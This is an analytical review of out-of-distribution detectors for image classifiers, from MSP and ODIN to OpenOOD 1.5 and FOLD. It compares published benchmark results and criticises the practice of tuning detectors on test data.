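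Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, examine which logits are worth using. They observe that the energy score adds the exponentials of the smaller logits to that of the largest, while MSP in effect subtracts the smaller logits. Which score is better depends on the classifier. On ImageNet with six sets of unfamiliar images, FPR95 was 78% for MSP and 86% for the energy score with a ResNet-50d, a convolutional network. With MobileNetV3, a smaller convolutional network, it was 75% for MSP and 64% for the energy score. With Swin, the maximum logit alone was the best of the three.

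Their method, ATLI, therefore chooses a sign for each logit by its rank in the sorted list.

ATLI = t_1 + (1/|M|) · Σ s_i t_i, summed over the ranks i in M

Here t_i is the i-th largest logit, standardised by subtracting the average value at that rank on training images and dividing by the standard deviation. M is a set of useful ranks, |M| is its size, and s_i is +1 or −1.

Choosing M and the signs requires unfamiliar examples, so ATLI creates synthetic ones from the training data. Half are equal blends of two training images from different classes. The other half are feature vectors sampled from low-probability regions of a normal distribution fitted to the training features. Shijo and colleagues score how well each rank separates training images from the synthetic examples and keep the best 100 of the 1,000 ranks. A rank gets a plus sign if its average logit is at least as high on training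 images as on the synthetic examples, and a minus sign otherwise.

Averaged over six classifiers, ATLI had an FPR95 of 47.8%, compared with 50.5% for GEN, 54.5% for the maximum logit and 58.3% for MSP. Its average AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 85.3% for GEN and 82.1% for MSP. These results are useful support for GEN because they come from a rival group and the six test sets include both kinds of scene. ATLI's lead is less secure, because ViM, a detector that combines logits with features, came within 0.2 points of its average AUROC and beat it on four of the six classifiers.

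The result also depends heavily on the stand-ins. Average AUROC fell to 77.2% with the artificial feature lists alone, well below the plain maximum logit, and was 86.4% with blended images alone. Shijo and colleagues compared these options on the same test sets as the main results, so it's unclear whether the mixture that did best would also be best for other images. Choosing the ranks separately for each classifier added little to AUROC. Using ranks 10 to 80 for every classifier gave 86.8%, though FPR95 was higher, at 50.2%. The researchers picked that range after looking at how well each rank detected real unfamiliar images, information that someone deploying the detector wouldn't have.

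## What the papers proposing new detectors reported

In 2017, Liang and colleagues reported that their detector, ODIN, reduced FPR95 from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%. The classifier was a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. FPR95 here is the percentage of Tiny ImageNet images that are wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

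Later detectors measured distances between feature vectors, altered the features before the last layer, or retrained the classifier. The papers proposing them also reported large gains over MSP, though the tests often differed between papers.

### ODIN

ODIN runs the classifier twice. The first run uses a high temperature T, such as 1,000, and finds the largest softmax probability, S. ODIN then calculates whether increasing or decreasing each pixel's value would raise S, and changes every pixel in that direction by the same small amount, ε.

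x' = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

Here ∇ log S is the gradient, which measures how log S changes with each pixel, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each change. The classifier then runs a second time, on the altered image x', and S(x'; T) is the detection score. The class label still comes from the original image.

Liang and colleagues tried values of ε from 0 to 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these changes each pixel by about one brightness level out of 256. They adapted the idea from adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to lower the probability of the correct class. ODIN instead raises the probability of the class the network already rates most probable. The step raises log S by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels, so the increase is larger for images where the classifier's confidence is more sensitive to small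 changes. Liang and colleagues found that the increase tends to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

A temperature of 1,000 makes the probabilities nearly equal. With ten classes, an image with one logit of 10 and nine of 0 gets a top probability of 10.09%. If the largest logit is 5 instead, the top probability is 10.05%, so the first image still ranks higher. Salehi and colleagues point out that calibration uses much lower temperatures, and that temperature generally contributes more to ODIN's performance than the change to the input does.

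Tiny ImageNet photographs are larger than CIFAR images, so Liang and colleagues made two versions of the test set. "Crop" contains random patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and "resize" contains whole photographs shrunk to that size. The headline result used the crop version. The table shows results for both versions with both main classifiers, a DenseNet and a wide residual network (WRN).

| Classifier and training data | Tiny ImageNet version | FPR95, MSP → ODIN | AUROC, MSP → ODIN |
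|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Crop | 34.7% → 4.3% | 95.3% → 99.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Resize | 40.8% → 7.5% | 94.1% → 98.5% |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | Crop | 38.9% → 23.4% | 92.9% → 94.2% |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | Resize | 45.6% → 25.5% | 91.0% → 92.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Crop | 67.8% → 17.3% | 83.0% → 97.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Resize | 82.2% → 44.3% | 70.4% → 90.7% |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | Crop | 66.6% → 43.9% | 82.0% → 90.8% |
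| WRN, CIFAR-100 | Resize | 79.2% → 55.9% | 72.2% → 84.0% |

ODIN improved on MSP in every row. Whether the unfamiliar images were patches or shrunk photographs made little difference on CIFAR-10, but the choice of classifier mattered much more. With the WRN, ODIN accepted 23.4% of the unfamiliar patches, more than five times as many as with the DenseNet, even though the WRN was the more accurate classifier.

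On CIFAR-100, the patches were clearly easier to detect than the shrunk photographs. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between each test set and CIFAR-100 and found that the patches tended to be further away, probably because a patch shows local detail and rarely a whole object. Synthetic noise produced the most extreme results. The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 95.4% of Gaussian noise images with MSP and 0.2% with ODIN.

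The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. With the WRN and shrunk photographs, FPR95 fell by 20 points but AUROC rose by only 1.1. ODIN must therefore have done worse than the baseline at some other thresholds. The area under the precision–recall curve, with CIFAR-10 as the positive class, fell from 89.7% to 89.0%.

The energy score also improved FPR95 much more than AUROC. Liu, Owens and colleagues tested a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 on six sets of unfamiliar images. They reported that average FPR95 fell from 51.0% with maximum softmax probability to 33.0% with the energy score, while average AUROC rose from 90.9% to 91.9%. A reader who sees only the FPR95 result would expect a much bigger change in how well the score ranks images.

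### Distances between features

MSP can be high for an image whose features are unlike those of any training image, if those features fall well inside the region of one class. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) therefore measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The score of an image with features h is the negative of its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

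score = max over classes c of −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation relative to the usual variation. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An image that differs from the class mean by 5 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (5/10)² = 0.25, while one that differs by 5 in only the second has a squared distance of (5/1)² = 25. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance is the same for both images, and it was a worse detector in Lee and colleagues' tests.

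The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such features lead to class probabilities in exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also have features with other distributions, and they write only that the features "might" be normal. As experimental support, they report that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the original classifier.

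Two additions make the detector stronger. The first changes the input slightly, as ODIN does, but in the direction that raises the distance-based score. The second computes a distance at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum, so the detector can also use simple visual features from early layers. Lee and colleagues tested each addition on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the SVHN house numbers as unfamiliar images.

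| Detector | House numbers accepted (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| With the input change | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| With both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The full detector accepted 64 percentage points fewer house numbers than MSP, but the distance alone accounted for only 22 of those points and performed much worse than ODIN. The other 42 came from the additions, which are also the parts that need tuning. Their settings are the size of the input change and a weight for each layer. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression on validation images.

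Other detectors use feature distances without assuming that the features follow a normal distribution. The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) stores the feature vectors of the training images, finds the k closest to that of a new image, and treats a large distance as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. It can therefore handle a class whose images form several clusters, even if the class mean lies in an empty region between them. But storing the features takes memory, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it could expose information about the training images to an attacker.

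ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features with logits. The features of familiar images vary mostly in a limited number of directions, which form the principal subspace. ViM splits a new image's feature vector into a part inside this subspace and a remainder at right angles to it. For example, if familiar images vary only along the first two of three features, the vector (4, 3, 0) has no remainder and (4, 3, 5) has a remainder of length 5. ViM scales this length and uses it as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class. An image can therefore look unfamiliar because its known-class logits are low, because its features fall outside the principal subspace, or both.

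### Clipping and pruning activations

ReAct and ASH keep the usual logit-based scores but change the features from which the last layer computes the logits. ReAct caps every activation at a fixed level, on the theory that an unfamiliar image can activate a few features unusually strongly and that these alone can produce a large logit.

Suppose a class logit is the sum of ten features. A familiar image activates all ten at 1, for a logit of 10, while an unfamiliar image activates one at 12 and the rest at 0, for a logit of 12. Scoring by maximum logit would wrongly rate the unfamiliar image as more familiar. Capping each feature at 2 lowers the unfamiliar image's logit to 2 and leaves the familiar image's at 10.

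ASH (activation shaping) removes most of the activations in a late layer, starting with the smallest, on the assumption that weak activations are mostly noise. It then simplifies the rest, for instance by giving them all the same value. ReAct caps the largest activations, which ASH relies on, yet both methods can improve the same score. The researcher has to choose the height of the cap for ReAct and the share of activations to remove for ASH.

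### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, proposed by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, trains the classifier on a large collection of unfamiliar images, called outliers, along with its normal training images, and penalises it for confidence on the outliers. For a familiar image x with correct class y and an outlier x', the loss is as follows.

loss = −log p_y(x) − λ · (1/K) · [log p_1(x') + … + log p_K(x')]

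The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, weighted by λ, is lowest when the model gives all K classes equal probability on the outlier. With ten classes, the second term before weighting is 2.30 if every class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others 1% each.

Hendrycks and his co-authors used wide residual networks and took the outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images. Averaged over their test sets, AUROC rose from 89% to 98% for CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 88% for CIFAR-100. MSP was the detection score throughout, so the improvement came from the change in training, not from a different way of reading the classifier's output. That training includes examples of unfamiliar images, and the advantage over plain MSP may depend on how closely those examples resemble the test images.

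### Settings tuned on the test data

ODIN has two settings, the temperature and the size of the input change, ε. To choose them, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each set of unfamiliar images and tried every combination of 10 temperatures and 21 values of ε. For each set, they kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and reported results on the remaining images.

MSP is ODIN with T = 1 and ε = 0. That combination was one of the 210 candidates in ODIN's search, so ODIN could not do worse than MSP on the 1,000 tuning images. MSP had no settings to tune.

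The main problem is that the tuning images came from the same source as the test images, so ODIN was tuned to the kind of unfamiliar image it would be tested on. Lucky choices matter less, since with 1,000 images, random variation moves an FPR95 of about 35% by only a point or two. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), which modifies the method, notes that the search runs separately for every set of unfamiliar images and produces a different ε for each. The published results therefore describe several detectors, each tuned to one kind of image, whereas a deployed classifier needs a single setting for images from sources not known in advance.

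Liang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, writing that the choice of unfamiliar images for tuning appears to be unimportant and referring to supporting tests in an appendix. Lee and colleagues still objected that examples of the unfamiliar images are often unavailable in advance. They claim that their detector keeps its performance when tuned on training data alone.

Zhang and colleagues list what they call erroneous practices and describe one of them, leaking information about test images, as "pervasive". They name three papers that trained a model or tuned settings with unfamiliar test data: Perera and Patel's 2019 paper, the ODIN paper, and Kong and Ramanan's 2021 paper introducing the detector OpenGAN. Elsewhere they give a longer list of papers that chose settings using test samples, including Lee and colleagues' paper and *Generalized ODIN*.

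It is debatable whether *Generalized ODIN* belongs on Zhang and colleagues' longer list. *Generalized ODIN* changed the search for ε with the stated aim of not relying on unfamiliar images. The list refers to familiar and unfamiliar test samples together, so Zhang and colleagues may have had the familiar ones in mind, but they don't say so. Using familiar test images to choose a setting is also a fault, though it provides no information about the unfamiliar images to come.

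A related problem arises when a detector trains on outliers from categories that are also in the test set. The classifier learns to recognise those categories, so the test no longer measures how it handles unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues admit that some categories appeared in both the training outliers and the test images of the first version of OpenOOD, which "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". They removed the overlap in version 1.5, which also provides tuning images from unfamiliar categories that aren't in the test sets.

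### Test sets that changed from paper to paper

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed the test settings of more than 100 recent papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition from the main machine learning and computer vision conferences. They recorded each paper's training datasets and the sets of unfamiliar images paired with them, and found no consistent pattern. Papers on open-set recognition were more consistent but used much smaller tests, such as six CIFAR-10 classes against the other four. Several papers used test images that Zhang and colleagues marked as unrealistic or faulty, including some with visible traces of resizing. The inconsistency continued after the first version of OpenOOD appeared in 2022.

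The survey covers datasets and doesn't count how many papers tuned on test data. Calling this practice "pervasive" is therefore a judgement based on a few named examples, while the claim about inconsistent test sets is based on the full sample.

*Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows how much the choice of test sets can matter. In it, Al Azad, Sayem and Ibrahim (2025) propose PRISM, which trains a classifier so that its outputs for familiar images lie in a restricted subspace. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with six sets of unfamiliar images. Three of these, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), LSUN and iSUN (both scenes), are not in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark. The first column of results below contains their published averages, and each of the other two averages the same results over three of the test sets. KNN+ is a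 version of the nearest-neighbour detector with a specially trained network.

| Detector | Average FPR95, all six sets | LSUN, iSUN and Places365 | SVHN, FashionMNIST and Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.7% | 44.1% | 59.2% |
| Energy score | 30.5% | 18.3% | 42.6% |
| ODIN | 25.9% | 16.8% | 35.1% |
| KNN+ | 18.8% | 23.8% | 13.9% |
| PRISM | 14.8% | 19.9% | 9.6% |

PRISM performs best over all six test sets combined, but on the three sets of scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365), ODIN and the energy score both beat it, and KNN+ drops to fourth. Researchers who tested only on those three sets, all common choices, could therefore have correctly reported that ODIN, a method from 2017, was still the best of the five. PRISM's lead over MSP on individual test sets ranged from 19 points on Places365 to 67 on SVHN.

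The published table also shows why a margin over MSP is a poor measure of what a new paper adds. PRISM's average FPR95 was 37 points lower than MSP's but only about one point lower than that of SNN, an earlier detector that also looks for a small set of useful feature directions.

Researchers mostly chose easy test sets. Zhang and colleagues note that most sets of unfamiliar images in earlier papers would count as far-OOD in their benchmark. They also found that scores had improved more slowly on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images, and suggest that this may be partly because researchers designed their detectors around far-OOD tests. A large average gain on digits, textures and scenes may therefore be weak evidence that a detector is better at flagging an unfamiliar animal that resembles a known one.

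The comparison detectors in a paper can also do unexpectedly badly. CIDER trains the network to form compact, well-separated classes. In Al Azad and colleagues' table, it had an average AUROC of 78%, compared with 92% for MSP. Zhang and colleagues measured 95% for CIDER on their far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. The networks and some of the test sets differ, so the gap doesn't show that either group made a mistake, but a reader who saw only Al Azad and colleagues' table would conclude that CIDER's training made detection worse.

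Results from one architecture may also not hold for others. ODIN's results varied greatly between two convolutional networks in the same paper, and according to Zhang and colleagues, most post-hoc detectors are particularly suited to convolutional networks.

### The case for the original papers

Much of this criticism relies on rules that didn't exist when the early papers appeared. Hendrycks and Gimpel's advice to later researchers included no rule for tuning, because their method had nothing to tune. The first version of OpenOOD came five years after ODIN, and its data also needed correcting later.

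The early papers were also open about their methods. Liang and colleagues described the held-out images, listed every value they tried and published results for both classifiers, including the weaker results. They also explained the tuning on test data, which is how critics know about it. Lee and colleagues published a table showing that the distance alone did worse than ODIN.

It is also defensible to tune a detector on some unfamiliar images. A company that runs a food classifier can easily collect photographs of pets and faces for tuning. Zhang and colleagues allow this in OpenOOD 1.5 and object only when the tuning images come from the test data or its categories. The fair test of ODIN would have been to choose one pair of settings on one collection of unfamiliar images and keep it for all the others.

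Some of the gains did not depend on favourable tests. When Zhang and colleagues re-tested the detectors using separate images for tuning, ReAct averaged an AUROC of 94% and ASH 96% on ImageNet's far-OOD sets, compared with 85% for MSP. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, outlier exposure averaged 95%, compared with 88% for MSP. These improvements are substantial, though neither result held for every dataset.

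### FOLD, a detector from 2026

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector called FOLD and test it under the OpenOOD 1.5 protocol. FOLD is based on the observation that a network's loss is flatter around familiar images than around unfamiliar ones, meaning that a small change to the network's weights alters the slope of the loss less. The trace of the Hessian (the sum of the diagonal entries in a matrix of second derivatives) summarises the loss's curvature in one number. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the trace was 1.7 times as high on near-OOD images as on familiar ones, and 2.3 times as high on far-OOD images.

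Computing the curvature for all of a network's weights would be slow, so FOLD uses the curvature of the energy score with respect to the last layer's features. This can be calculated from the class probabilities p_i and the last layer's weight vectors w_i.

trace = p_1‖w_1‖² + … + p_K‖w_K‖² − ‖p_1 w_1 + … + p_K w_K‖²

The expression measures how spread out the classes' weight vectors are, counting each class in proportion to its probability. It is zero if one class has a probability of 1, and it grows as the classifier divides probability among classes with different weights. A high value marks the image as unfamiliar.

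FOLD is therefore closer to MSP than its description in terms of curvature suggests. Ordinary training tends to make the weight vectors equal in length and evenly spread. When they are, the trace is proportional to 1 − (p_1² + … + p_K²), so, like MSP, it depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are. The expression equals 0.12 for probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and 0.67 for three equal probabilities.

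Park and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified problem with two classes and normally distributed features, unfamiliar data has higher expected curvature. The proof assumes that the average unfamiliar image lies no further from the boundary between the classes than the average familiar one, which amounts to assuming that the classifier is less confident about the unfamiliar one. They describe the proof as intuition and not a guarantee.

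The other part of FOLD, partial feature normalisation, shortens the feature vector h before the last layer.

h' = h / ‖h‖^α

With α = 0 the feature vectors don't change, and with α = 1 every vector has length 1, so only its direction matters. With α = 0.2, a vector of length 100 shrinks to about 40 and one of length 10 to about 6. Dividing the features this way works like giving each image its own temperature, higher for images with longer feature vectors. Park and colleagues found that α near 1 works best on CIFAR-10 and α near 0.2 on ImageNet.

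They applied the same normalisation to MSP, a comparison that papers proposing new detectors often leave out. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Normalisation | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, FOLD | ImageNet-200, MSP | ImageNet-200, FOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 89.8% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Partial (α between 0 and 1) | 91.9% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Full (α = 1) | 92.0% | 92.5% | 87.7% | 62.2% |

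Most of FOLD's advantage over plain MSP on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) came from normalisation, which MSP can use too. On CIFAR-10, FOLD was no better than MSP without normalisation. The best version of FOLD beat plain MSP by 2.6 points, but normalisation alone improved MSP by 2.2 points. On ImageNet-200, FOLD beat plain MSP by 1.2 points, but its lead was only 0.3 points when both used partial normalisation.

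Across the four standard benchmarks (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and full ImageNet), FOLD averaged an AUROC of 87.2% and an FPR95 of 42.4%, compared with 84.4% and 48.7% for plain MSP. Adding ReAct's cap on activations improved FOLD's averages to 87.9% and 40.1%, so the combined detector beat MSP by 3.6 points of AUROC and 8.6 of FPR95. The abstract reports smaller improvements, 1.63 points of AUROC and 2.30 of FPR95, because it compares the combined detector with the best earlier detector on each measure.

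Park and colleagues follow OpenOOD 1.5 in treating unfamiliar images as positive, so their FPR95 figures are not comparable with ODIN's. For example, for MSP on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Lee and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 67.5% and Park and colleagues list 25.8%, even though the AUROCs were close, at 89.9% and 91.5%.

Park and colleagues chose FOLD's α using OpenOOD's separate set of unfamiliar images, which the shared protocol allows. They also offer AutoFOLD, a version that doesn't need unfamiliar images. For each familiar image, it deletes the logit of the correct class to imitate an image of an unknown class, then picks the α that best separates the originals from the imitations. AutoFOLD's average AUROC was 86.2%, which is 1.9 points above MSP, compared with 2.9 points for FOLD. On CIFAR-100, AutoFOLD reached 79.8%, compared with 81.9% for FOLD and 78.6% for MSP, which needs no tuning.

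## Re-tests under one protocol, from 2018 to OpenOOD

Independent re-tests began soon after ODIN appeared. Two small studies, from 2018 and 2021, examined how tuning data and the choice of datasets affect a comparison. OpenOOD then tested dozens of methods under one protocol, first in 2022 and then in a corrected version 1.5 in 2023.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each kind of unfamiliar image in their tests. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) instead chose each detector's settings on one set of unfamiliar images and tested it on another. They included MSP, ODIN and about a dozen other methods, from nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels to ensembles of networks.

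Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets at a time. The base classifier trains on the first, called the familiar dataset here. The experimenter uses the second, which is unfamiliar, to choose the threshold and any other settings. The third is also unfamiliar and is used only in the final test. Six datasets served in turn as the familiar one, from MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels to STL-10 photographs of 96 by 96. With two kinds of synthetic noise among the unfamiliar sets, this gave 308 combinations for each method. For comparison, Shafaei and colleagues also ran the older design, in which the second dataset is also the test set, on all 46 possible pairs.

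The drop was clearest for a network trained directly to tell the first dataset from the second. It separated those two almost perfectly, but its average accuracy on the third dataset was 68%, where guessing gives 50%. It had learnt what the second dataset looks like, which is little help with other kinds of unfamiliar images. In general, the methods with more freedom to adapt lost the most accuracy between the two designs. MSP has only a threshold to adjust, so it has little room to overfit in this way.

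ODIN was consistently the most accurate method on the larger photographs, even when its settings were chosen on unfamiliar images different from those in the test. Tuning on the test data therefore can't explain all of its original advantage over MSP. But every method did poorly on these photographs, with average accuracies between 60% and 78%, and Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none was suitable out of the box for high-dimensional images.

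Those accuracies look worse than the AUROCs in other papers partly because they are harder to score well on, since the threshold has to work on unfamiliar images it wasn't tuned on. Suppose familiar images all score above 0.95, the unfamiliar images used for tuning score about 0.50, and new unfamiliar images score about 0.90. A threshold of 0.75 separates the familiar images from the tuning images perfectly, but it also accepts every new image. Accuracy on an equal mix of familiar and new images is then 50%, while AUROC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, is 100%. A deployed detector needs a threshold, and its owner can't tune it on images nobody has seen yet, so accuracy is arguably the more realistic measure.

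MSP and ODIN were both more accurate on average with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, than with ResNet-50, although ResNets usually classify images better. Shafaei and colleagues used the same classifiers for every method that needs one, so this difference couldn't favour one detector over another.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP with ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of datasets. The familiar dataset in each pair was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, and all three detectors used the same ResNet-34. To avoid tuning on unfamiliar images, they fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000, left out its input perturbation, and ran the Mahalanobis detector on a single layer. They then repeated the comparison with only 10% of the training images, and again with settings tuned on unfamiliar images.

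| Pairs, out of 16, on which | No tuning, all training data | No tuning, 10% of data | Tuned, all training data | Tuned, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beat MSP | 14 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beat MSP | 14 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis beat ODIN | 12 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

The title overstates the results in the first column, where each newer detector, with all the training data and no tuning, beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs. Tajwar and colleagues call the methods inconsistent because none won on all 16, which is a demanding standard. A count of wins also doesn't show whether the losses were large.

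The effect of training set size is better evidence for their case. With a tenth of the training images, MSP beat the Mahalanobis detector on nine pairs, and ODIN went from losing to it on 12 pairs to beating it on 13. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the Mahalanobis detector's covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. For 500 features, the matrix has about 125,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. Their own detector, POD, averages an image's squared distance to 20 stored images of each class and needs no such matrix. It beat the Mahalanobis detector on four pairs with all the data and on ten with a tenth of it.

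They also built two artificial datasets of points in a plane to show that neither kind of score is always better. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier is extremely confident about them, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie next to the boundary, where confidence is low, but a few stray familiar points lie there too. MSP scores 100% on this dataset and the distance scores 32.5%. The features of real images could resemble either case, depending on which familiar and unfamiliar datasets one pairs.

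In the tuned results, ODIN lost to MSP on two pairs with all the training data. This should never have happened, because the candidate settings included plain MSP, as in ODIN's original search, and Tajwar and colleagues kept the best result for each pair. Differences between training runs may explain the losses.

Six of the 16 pairs used shrunken Tiny ImageNet or LSUN pictures as the unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues later excluded both sets from OpenOOD because the shrinking had left obvious traces, so some of the newer detectors may have won by detecting those traces. Tajwar and colleagues concluded more generally that OOD detection is too broad a problem for one method to perform best throughout, and that researchers should look for narrower settings where a method works reliably.

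### The first version of OpenOOD

Testing all the detectors fairly requires shared code, which Yang and colleagues set out to provide in 2022 with OpenOOD. They complained that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well, and that scores on some benchmarks were above 99%, where a further gain of 0.2 points means little. They brought 35 methods into one codebase, including some from anomaly detection, open-set recognition and data augmentation, and ran them on nine benchmarks.

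Yang and colleagues used one network per benchmark, with LeNet (a small early convolutional network) for MNIST, ResNet-18 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Where a method had a setting to tune, they tried five common values and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation images. For temperature scaling on ImageNet, for example, they tried 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They ran every method once, which they listed as the benchmark's weakness.

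OpenOOD concluded that the field had "progressed significantly", with recent post-hoc detectors generally doing better than earlier ones. KNN, from 2022, averaged 86.9% on the four near-OOD benchmarks, compared with 81.9% for MSP. Post-hoc detectors also generally did at least as well as methods that retrain the classifier, and training on extra unfamiliar images seemed unnecessary.

The average is limited evidence that the field has progressed. Of the 12 other post-hoc detectors with results on all four benchmarks, only KNN, ViM, ReAct and the maximum logit had a higher near-OOD average than MSP. GradNorm, a 2021 detector that uses the size of the network's gradients, averaged 69.4%. More than half of KNN's five-point lead over MSP came from ImageNet, where it led by 11.5 points, while on CIFAR-100 it was 0.2 points behind. On the open-set benchmarks, KNN's average lead was 1.6 points.

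### What changed in version 1.5

OpenOOD version 1.5 covers 40 methods: 20 post-hoc detectors (including MSP), 14 methods that change training, and six kinds of data augmentation. Zhang and colleagues added ImageNet-200 because it is practical to train classifiers on it repeatedly.

The new version uses separate images for tuning, training and testing. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the tuning images are 1,000 familiar ones held out from the test set and 1,000 from 20 Tiny ImageNet categories, none of which appears among the unfamiliar test images. On full ImageNet (ImageNet-1K), they are 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 from OpenImage-O, a collection of varied photographs. Methods that train on outliers use a separate collection. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet categories outside Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR's classes, leaving 597.

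This is much better than tuning with the test images, but the tuning and test data still aren't fully separate. The rest of Tiny ImageNet is a near-OOD test set for both CIFAR benchmarks, and the rest of OpenImage-O is a far-OOD test set for ImageNet. Tuned detectors therefore have some information that MSP lacks about how the images in one test set look, even though the tuning images include none of that set's categories.

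Zhang and colleagues also trained each CIFAR and ImageNet-200 classifier three times and reported the mean and standard deviation. For most detectors the spread was small. MSP's far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 90.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. OpenGAN, which trains a second network to recognise unfamiliar features, averaged 54.61% on the same images with a standard deviation of 15.51 points, so a single run of it could have been misleading. On full ImageNet they used one publicly available pre-trained ResNet-50, so they have no estimate of the spread between training runs.

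### The results of version 1.5

The table gives AUROC in per cent for MSP and seven other post-hoc detectors. The base classifier is a ResNet-18 except on ImageNet-1K, where it is the ResNet-50.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
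| Temperature scaling | 88.09 | 90.97 | 80.90 | 78.74 | 83.69 | 90.82 | 77.14 | 87.56 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 81.05 | 79.67 | 82.90 | 91.11 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy score | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 | 79.90 | 79.28 | 80.27 | 91.71 | 74.75 | 89.47 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 80.18 | 82.40 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 80.77 | 80.39 | 81.87 | 92.31 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
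| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.20 | 80.58 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

In Zhang and colleagues' full table, only temperature scaling, out of 19 other post-hoc detectors, beat MSP in all eight columns, though they don't report this count themselves. It was also the only one to beat MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, at 83.69% against 83.34%. Even without that column, it would be the only detector to beat MSP in every column, because the next most consistent, the maximum logit, did so in only six of the eight.

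Temperature scaling is MSP with one extra setting, so it is barely a separate method. It beat MSP by 0.8 points on average. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD images it led by only 0.06 points, much less than the variation between training runs, so that result is arguably a tie.

Counting column by column shows where the newer detectors helped. OpenGAN has no result on ImageNet-1K, which leaves 18 detectors there.

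| Benchmark | Beat MSP, near-OOD | Largest lead, near-OOD | Beat MSP, far-OOD | Largest lead, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 19 | 2.61 (KNN) | 6 of 19 | 2.75 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 of 19 | 0.78 (maximum logit) | 11 of 19 | 5.16 (RMDS) |
| ImageNet-200 | 1 of 19 | 0.35 (temperature scaling) | 10 of 19 | 3.77 (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K | 6 of 18 | 2.15 (ASH) | 14 of 18 | 10.51 (ASH) |

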